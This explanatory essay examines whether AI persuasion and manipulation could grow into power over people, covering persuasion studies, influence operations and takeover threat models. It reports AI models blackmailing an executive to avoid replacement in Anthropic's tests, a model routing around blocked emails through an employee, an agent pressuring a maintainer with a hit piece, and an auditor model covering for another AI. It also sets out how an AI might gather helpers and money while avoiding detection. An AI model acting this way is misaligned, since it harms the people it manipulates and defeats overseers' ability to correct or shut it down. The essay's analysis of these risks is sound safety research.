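In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

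The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. It was 11.76 points for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. If the control group averaged 50 afterwards, the people who had talked to GPT-4o would average about 62.

We can't tell from a 12-point rise in the average how many people changed sides. The average would rise by 12 if everybody moved by 12 points, and many would then stay on the side where they began. It would also rise by 12 if 24 people in a hundred moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. The effect also fades. In one part of the study, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change a month after talking to GPT-4o. If the same share lasted in this example, the 62 would fall to about 54 or 55.

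The study compared several possible sources of persuasive power:

- **Conversation.** A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, as Hackenburg and colleagues add in the version for *Science*. A conversation with the same model was about half as persuasive again.
- **Size.** Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently afterwards.
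- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.
- **Personal information.** Telling the model about the participant's views or background added less than half a point on average.
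- **Strategy.** An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with claims that a listener could in principle check. This result surprised many people who had expected AI to succeed by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

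Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims and found 81% accurate overall. They compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When they told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

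Being false does not seem to make a claim more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," the co-author David Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

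An AI acting on its own could therefore be persuasive without a secret profile of its target or a special talent for lying. The result for small models also means that a company's safeguards on its best model would not stop other people from getting persuasive AI.

### Against paid persuaders and champion debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human. The study measured opinions only immediately after the debate.

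This seems to contradict the finding that personal information hardly helps. That finding is more reliable because it comes from a larger sample. It also has some support from *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal information may still help in a structured debate, where the model has only a few chances to choose its argument.

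Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion with a quiz rather than a political topic. About 1,200 Americans earned money for correct answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude's suggestion 67.5% of the time and a human's 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was larger when the suggested answer was wrong. The experiment is useful because accepting a wrong answer could cost participants money, but it did not test whether anyone still believed the wrong answers weeks later.

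The human persuaders in both studies were ordinary members of the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026, mostly about ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

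The opposition included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and a third consisted of professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
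|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance. Even when human persuaders were assessed individually rather than on average, none of the 318 was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

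Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

AI's advantage in persuasion is mostly speed and volume, and nothing in an ordinary chat slows it down. Each of its messages is about as persuasive as one from a well-coached champion.

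Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied.

#### How long the effect lasted

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after most of them had talked to a persuader. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

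The study also shows that AI still falls short of super-persuasion. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. So the AI failed to persuade slightly more than half of the opponents, even though the policy questions had a reasonable case for both sides. Persuading most people of something absurd, or something that would ruin them, would surely be much harder.

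### Votes, petitions and donations

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, the shift among opposing voters was around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

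These effects are larger than the typical effect of a video advert, but the comparison favours AI because an advert lasts half a minute and cannot answer questions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem, as it compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30–60 seconds and found the chatbots more persuasive. More worryingly, the models in that trial never refused the political persuasion task in any conversation.

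An AI that needs somebody to act gains little from only changing that person's opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI led people to sign petitions, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second increase amounts to about 20 extra signatures for every hundred participants.

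The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, although it added 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies added nearly 24. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures it gained came mainly from existing supporters. This suggests that it would be easier for a manipulative AI to mobilise people who agree with it than to convert opponents into helpers.

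In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

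### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

The experiments so far mostly measured persuasion, whether or not it was manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation itself by testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements, and could then back them with a petition, a consultation or part of their bonus.

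The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose a riskier investment. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and let the other choose its own methods, as long as it didn't deceive the participant. A comparison group read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to an AI.

Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version without that instruction. The 8.8% is some evidence that Gemini tends to use these tactics even when nobody asks for them. But the researchers had supplied the hidden goal, so the test does not show that Gemini would try to influence anyone without being given one.

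Manipulation was a poor predictor of success. On policy questions, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Instructions to manipulate helped more on investments. On supplements, the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

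Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which do not translate directly into percentage points. If 20 out of 100 people change their minds after reading the cards, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 0.5, which is about 33 people out of 100, not 40. The study used fictitious investments and supplements because it would be unethical to talk participants into real harm.

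### What the experiments leave out

An AI in the real world would first have to get somebody's attention, whereas the participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. Half of the conversations in the contest with experts lasted 14 minutes or more, much longer than most people would spend on a political message from a stranger. But some participants were evidently interested, because those in the 2025 study continued for seven exchanges on average when they could have stopped after two without losing pay.

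The studies also didn't include a rival chatbot arguing the other side. In an election, a voter may talk to chatbots from both sides. Lin and colleagues found that models could move people in either direction, so the effects would partly cancel out. An AI that influences someone in a private conversation has no such opponent, unless the person asks a friend for advice.

People sacrifice very little by signing a petition or giving up part of £1. Nobody has shown that an AI can persuade people in one conversation to give away their savings, break the law or betray an employer. Participants in the campaign experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could be different (Nature Asia, 2025).

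Some of the omissions may make AI look weaker than it is. Most participants had only one or a few conversations with a stranger, while many people talk to the same chatbot every day for months and come to trust it. Friends are often more persuasive than strangers, and a familiar chatbot might have a similar advantage. The models in these experiments are also older than the best systems of December 2026.

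### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

Influence campaigns show how people use AI to persuade audiences who are not paid to listen. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. OpenAI had not previously reported a campaign that it considered high-impact.

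The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they also used it to write updates for their bosses.

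The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they produced nearly 100 articles, and Antoniuk reports that these appeared in about a dozen outlets. The operators also posted many AI-written comments on social media, but these appear to have attracted little attention.

Both campaigns did best when they relied on the credibility of a research centre or a news outlet. The mass commenting, which depended most directly on AI's ability to produce text, achieved the least. This suggests that access to an audience matters more than eloquence, at least for short public messages. It is weaker evidence about conversation, which was more persuasive than a written message in the experiments. Both campaigns also involved people misusing AI rather than an AI acting on its own, and the most successful campaigns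 may have gone undetected.

AI has done better in a public online discussion. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum whose users invite others to change their minds. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments changed users' minds several times as often as human comments usually did. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators objected, so the result never went through peer review. It also comes from an unusually open-minded audience.

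The best example of an AI trying to manipulate someone on its own initiative is still the agent that invented online identities in AISI's hacking exercise. It failed to manipulate a volunteer who had good reason to check its code.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

One argument that AI persuasion has a ceiling is that people can ignore messages, and they have beliefs and interests that arguments don't easily change. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits. Distrust may also limit persuasion. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT is less able to correct economic misconceptions when people think it is politically biased. But in experiments, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive.

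Gains in persuasiveness also seem to diminish. Models become only slightly more persuasive when developers train them with ten times the computing power. In the contest with experts, the AI made three times as many claims when it could write freely, and its effect was about 4 points larger. If every further tripling added the same amount, a model would need about 330 claims in one conversation to raise its effect from 14 points to 22, and few people would read them all. Moving an audience's average rating from 30 to 80 would require an effect of 50 points, far larger than any in these experiments.

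One reason to doubt that persuasion has a ceiling is that AI has already gone beyond the human range. Before 2026, it was reasonable to think that champion debaters were near the limit of what conversation can do. The experiments also tested only a small share of the possible methods. Hackenburg and colleagues regard the gain from their persuasion training as a lower bound, because their system chose among replies that all followed the same strategy. Voice, video and months of daily contact remain largely untested. Con artists and cult leaders sometimes persuade people to give up everything they own, usually after a long period of winning their trust.

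Tricksters and cult leaders succeed with only a small minority of people, and they choose those who are likely to respond. Their success shows that extreme influence over some people is possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have such influence over most people. On present evidence, there is probably a limit, well below super-persuasion, to how much an AI could sway a stranger in a single conversation. We have much less reason to be confident of such a limit for an AI that someone has trusted for a year, or for one that can approach millions of people and concentrate on the few who respond.

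### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could create content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is close to super-persuasion. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion.

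In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It decided to handle the risk through rules for customers, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The October 2026 report on Russia and Iran came out of this approach. The approach is a reasonable way to catch propagandists who use ChatGPT, but it is poorly suited to an AI acting on its own, because OpenAI would have no customer to ban if a model started manipulating its staff.

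Google DeepMind, by contrast, set a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to manipulate people, substantially changing their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and causing severe harm. That November, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, based partly on experiments that Akbulut and colleagues later published in full.

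The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The others are loss of control, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On manipulation, the code covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all signed the voluntary code, although OpenAI dropped manipulation from its own framework.

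The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, is binding, but its ban is narrower and covers only manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also count failed attempts at manipulation, because a company can observe a model's tactics before release but can hardly observe the harm. But in their own results, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds.

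As publicly worded, Google DeepMind's threshold and the EU code set no numerical limit. It is unclear from either whether a model would qualify if it shifted opinions by 13 points on the day but by 2 points when measured several months later.

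## From influence over people to money and power

An AI that moves someone's opinion of a tax by 13 points has not gained any power. The person still has their money, job and vote, and may well drift back to their old opinion within months. The argument that persuasion leads to power needs four further premises, each of which faces a reasonable objection:

1. The AI reaches people who control something it can use, such as money, computers, staff or weapons. Most people control very little of this, and those who control a lot have assistants and lawyers who filter what reaches them.
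2. These people act on the AI's wishes at a cost to themselves. Volunteers in experiments signed petitions or gave up a few pence, which is weak evidence that a banker would risk prison.
3. The gains accumulate. But followers drift away, money runs out, and the law treats whatever an AI agent earns as someone else's property.
4. Nobody with the power to stop the AI notices, or those who notice don't object. But every helper is a person who could talk.

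These objections are weaker against an AI that people have already given access. An assistant that drafts a chief executive's emails doesn't have to get past a secretary to reach the executive. It may also never need to ask for a sacrifice, if it can recommend things that look sensible and also serve its own goals.

The objection about secrecy is the hardest to answer, because the risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of helpers. If each person the AI approaches has a probability *p* of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody has reported it after *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the AI has a 37% chance of staying secret after 100 approaches and less than 1% after 500. An AI that needs a few powerful helpers is therefore much less likely to be exposed than one that needs a mass movement, unless the helpers see nothing worth reporting.

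### Why an AI without robots would need people

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rogue AI would have to rely on humans until robots become as dexterous and common as people. It would need human industry even for its electricity and hardware. Persuasion may then be its main way to act in the physical world, though the paper also mentions payment, blackmail and hacking.

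They think this route is most dangerous where power is concentrated. In a strict hierarchy, an AI has to influence only the leaders, who can influence everyone below them. For example, it might persuade a dictator to help it in exchange for technological or political advantages.

That example is a trade, so the AI would need only something the dictator wanted, not superhuman persuasive skill. But dictators are usually wary of anyone who might replace them, and this one could still cut the power to the data centre. An AI that depends on people to run power stations would also lose its electricity if it killed them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a bargain would last only while neither side was sure of winning a conflict. On their account, an AI might use human help to move from a weak position to a strong one, and the catastrophe would come later, once it no longer needed that help.

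#### An adult and a child

Bengio and colleagues compare superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interests. The adult may know more, reason better, manipulate more skilfully and be willing to ignore ethical limits.

The comparison works best for knowledge. Someone who relies on an AI to explain a contract they can't understand is in much the same position as a child. It explains less well why adults get their way. Adults control a child's food, home and bedtime, and children learn early to obey them, whereas an AI starts with no such authority. Even with that authority, an adult's superior reasoning doesn't guarantee that a three-year-old will go to bed.

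Children also face adults more or less alone, while a minister has colleagues, lawyers and time to think. Societies protect children partly by requiring someone else's agreement before they sign contracts or spend large sums, and organisations can restrict their leaders in the same way.

Bengio and colleagues also point to the board game Go, in which AI found strategies that the best players had not imagined. But an AI can practise Go by playing millions of games against itself, whereas it can't practise on the dictator. It might practise on millions of ordinary chatbot users, although what works on them may not work on him.

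### The users who campaigned for GPT-4o

People can become attached enough to a chatbot to protest its removal. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI had restored the model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it, such as for work.

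OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision when users protested. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around this retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users also found the newer model colder. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had made its newer models warmer in response to the earlier complaints.

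The campaign is a precursor because users tried to stop a developer from withdrawing a model, and succeeded for six months. OpenAI also had safety reasons to prefer the replacement. It had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering, and it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that emotional attachment to a model is itself a safety concern, because it can lead users to oppose the model's retirement.

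Nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised the campaign or tried to save itself. There were also few protesters. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied came from 6,270, and posting takes almost no effort. OpenAI had a commercial reason to please paying customers the first time. The case makes it plausible that a model could find defenders if it sought them, but it's weak evidence that they would do more than complain.

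### AI advice to officials and executives

People in power already ask AI for advice. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often used chatbots for a second opinion. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." The next month, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public contracts, although Rama remained responsible for it. Armed forces have relied more heavily on AI advice, as the use of Maven in Iran showed.

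Advice is a convenient form of influence because the listener may lose nothing by following it. Bengio and colleagues imagine a person choosing between two actions while an AI nudges them towards the one that favours its plan. If both actions are defensible, no single recommendation looks suspicious. Someone would have to compare many recommendations and know the AI's goal to find the pattern.

There is no public evidence that an AI has steered an official in this way for its own purposes. The failures that have come to light look like ordinary errors. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for an A$440,000 report. An academic had noticed that the report cited works that don't exist, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model to prepare it. The government had published the report without catching the invented references,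 which are much easier to spot than slanted advice.

### Agents that hold money or hire people

In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. Later that year, its posts helped start a craze for a cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the tokens that people had sent to the chatbot became worth more than $1 million. The chatbot attracted the money largely by being entertaining. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the funds, and speculative crazes are too unpredictable for most con artists to rely on.

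Running an ordinary business has been harder. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because employees talked Claude into giving them discounts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the shop as now profitable.

An agent with money can pay people instead of winning them over. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks online or in the physical world. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings visible on 20 February and found that 99 had come through channels designed for software, and that the median price was $25 per worker. The website claimed 539,000 registered workers. Workers couldn't reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them, because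 the website labelled nearly every employer as human, including those behind all 99 listings that had come through the software channels.

These numbers don't show how many of the employers were AI systems, since a person can also post through a software channel. Many of the jobs may never have been done. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker taking the job.

The market still looked small three months later. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks on 31 May, 72 of which labelled the employer as an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and two rival websites had one listing between them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the early measurements over time and on other platforms before generalising from them.

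So an AI could probably already hire someone for an errand without revealing that it was an AI. But hiring a worker is very different from having an ally. Someone who earns $25 has no particular reason to keep a secret, and would want far more money or a much stronger motive to take a serious risk.

### The blackmail experiments

An AI doesn't need affection or money to coerce someone. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would blackmail an executive at a simulated company without being told to. Each model played Alex, an AI that oversaw the company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had different goals.

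Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each sent the threat in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Many models wrote in their reasoning that the threat was unethical but still sent it.

Anthropic varied the scenario to find out what caused the behaviour:

| Situation | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a system with different goals | 96% | 80% |
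| Replacement by a system with the same goals | 86% | About 0% |
| No replacement and no conflict over goals | 0% | 0% |

Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the rate at which it did so from 96% to 37%, which is still too high to rely on such an instruction.

The scenario was highly artificial. Its designers arranged the emails to make blackmail seem like the only option left, implying that honest arguments had failed and that nobody could overrule Johnson in time. They also kept revising the scenario to make two of Anthropic's own models misbehave more often. The rates therefore apply to models that seem to have no other option, and we can't use them to estimate how often an AI office assistant would threaten its boss. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

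Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the explanation that the models blackmailed him because they recognised the scenario as fiction, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

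#### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Training an earlier model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well, which is encouraging because those examples were so different from the test.

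The perfect scores are less reassuring than they sound because newer models often recognise the test. Willison quotes the safety report for Haiku 4.5, which omits full results for this reason. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, so the training probably improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests.

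Lynch and colleagues also found an AI using gentler methods to get a person to act for it. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that Anthropic was about to publish a misleading safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and the software blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then gave a frightened employee the evidence, told her repeatedly what was at stake, and helped her word a public question to look routine. It also warned her about the risk to her job. Another AI played the employee, so the simulation shows what the model would try, but not whether a real person would agree to it.

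#### A real attempt at pressure

At least one real case has occurred since then. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, turned it down. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him on the project's rule that a human who understands the code must be involved. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to force him to reverse his decision.

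The attack didn't work. Shambaugh publicised it, and the agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. Longterm Wiki reproduces Shambaugh's report that the agent's anonymous operator came forward and described it as a social experiment. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Outsiders can't be sure how much the operator's instructions contributed to it.

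An AI also reveals that it is dangerous when it threatens someone. The simulation didn't show this disadvantage because its fictional victim, Kyle Johnson, never got to respond. A real executive could confess to the affair, show the message to a colleague and have the system switched off.

### What human manipulators needed besides charm

The financier Bernard Madoff paid his earlier investors with money from later ones. When his fraud collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which didn't exist. He was persuasive, but he also had a respected trading firm, a past term as chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, employees who forged records, and a tiny accounting firm that approved them. An analyst, Harry Markopolos, had been warning regulators since 2000, so the premise that nobody stops the manipulator can hold for years even when somebody notices.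 Madoff's fraud ended when worried clients asked for more money than he had.

Jim Jones, who led a religious movement called the Peoples Temple, used his followers to gain political influence. He could supply campaigns with volunteers, and in 1976 San Francisco's mayor appointed him to the city's housing authority. His hold over his followers was strongest after about a thousand of them moved to a remote settlement in Guyana, where armed guards discouraged them from leaving. More than 900 people died there and at a nearby airstrip in November 1978.

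Choi Soon-sil held no office in South Korea, but she had been a friend of President Park Geun-hye for about 40 years. Large companies gave roughly $70 million to foundations linked to her. Journalists exposed her influence in 2016, Park lost the presidency the following March, and Choi went to prison. In imperial Russia, Grigori Rasputin gained similar influence because the empress believed he could help her haemophiliac son. He kept it until a group of noblemen and their allies murdered him in 1916.

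All four had a recognisable identity and years to build trust. Choi and Rasputin also had access to a single powerful person, and Jones could isolate his followers from anyone who might contradict him. An AI has no face, family or legal standing, so it would probably need a person or a company to act in its name. It could get time to build trust and access to powerful people by doing its job. Rasputin's career suggests that a leader may value an adviser more for seeming useful than for being eloquent.

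Choi and Rasputin depended on rulers for their power and lost it when someone removed them or their patron. An AI that exists in many copies may be harder to remove, though a developer can still withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The cases of Choi and Rasputin also make manipulation look easier than it is, because the many people who tried to gain power this way and failed have been forgotten.

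### Rivals, committees and auditors

A leader can check one AI's advice by asking another. This helps if the second AI is independent, but two assistants built on the same model may share the same flaw. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of them copies of one model, did not report one another.

Sharing a decision among several people protects against manipulation only under certain conditions. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each member of a five-person board, independently of the others. Its chance of winning a majority is about 16%, and its chance of persuading all five is about 0.2%. But if it has a 70% chance with each member, it wins a majority 84% of the time, so winning the vote is easier than persuading a single director. Requiring unanimity is safer. If all five directors use the same assistant, their decisions are no longer independent, and the board offers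 much less protection than calculated here.

Audits can find missing money even when every payment looked reasonable. They worked badly against Madoff because his auditor wasn't doing the job, and AI auditors may have a different weakness. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on moral grounds, so the correct answer was no. When the prompt said that answering no would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered yes 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said that answering yes would have that effect instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. Clearer instructions also reduced the error rate, to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to answer in the required form. An auditor that shares the values of the system it is checking may protect that system, so people or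 very different models should still do some auditing.

Identity checks make it harder for an AI to open a bank account or pose as someone's boss. They are needed because faces and voices are no longer good proof of identity. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A call to a known number might have prevented the loss. But an AI can get around some checks by using cryptocurrency or hiring people. Markets such as RentAHuman could do more to screen their listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings as suspicious, with only one false alarm.

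### Public distrust of AI

Many people are already suspicious of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

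This distrust would make it difficult for an AI to seek power openly, and voters would probably support switching off a system caught manipulating a government. Distrust offers less protection in a private conversation, where people may not know they are dealing with an AI. In experiments, knowing this has not made them noticeably harder to persuade. Someone can also fear AI in general while trusting the assistant they talk to every day. If that person is a president or a chief executive, the public's suspicion won't help much until somebody else discovers the manipulation.

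## Do the scenarios add up to a catastrophe?

In each of the three scenarios, the AI lacks something important. An AI that hacks a power station cannot stop the staff from restarting the station by hand. An AI that commands robots has very few of them, and one that persuades people has no money or legal standing of its own. Someone who doubts each scenario on its own might still worry about the three combined, because success in one could supply what another lacks.

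### How the scenarios could help one another

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists resources that an AI seeking power might want, including money, computing power, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence and secrecy. It also discusses what might stop the AI from getting them. Hacking can bring an AI money and computing power, and influence can bring it people who do physical work for it. Machines could eventually do that work instead, which would make the AI less dependent on people's cooperation.

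All of these gains have limits. Carlsmith points out that an AI's absolute skill at hacking matters less than its skill relative to the defences of the time. Computing power may be plentiful in an economy that relies on AI, but other customers will want it too, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Automated factories are easier for an AI to control than factories that need workers, but they have to be built first. In 2026, an AI with stolen money and computers would still need people for nearly all physical work.

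An attempt at one scenario can also undermine another. A company that catches its AI assistant breaking into computers is unlikely to keep taking the assistant's advice. A single defence may stop all three scenarios, since an AI with no computers to run on can't hack, steer robots or talk to anyone. The scenarios are therefore more likely to succeed or fail together than if they were unrelated.

### The self-sufficiency problem

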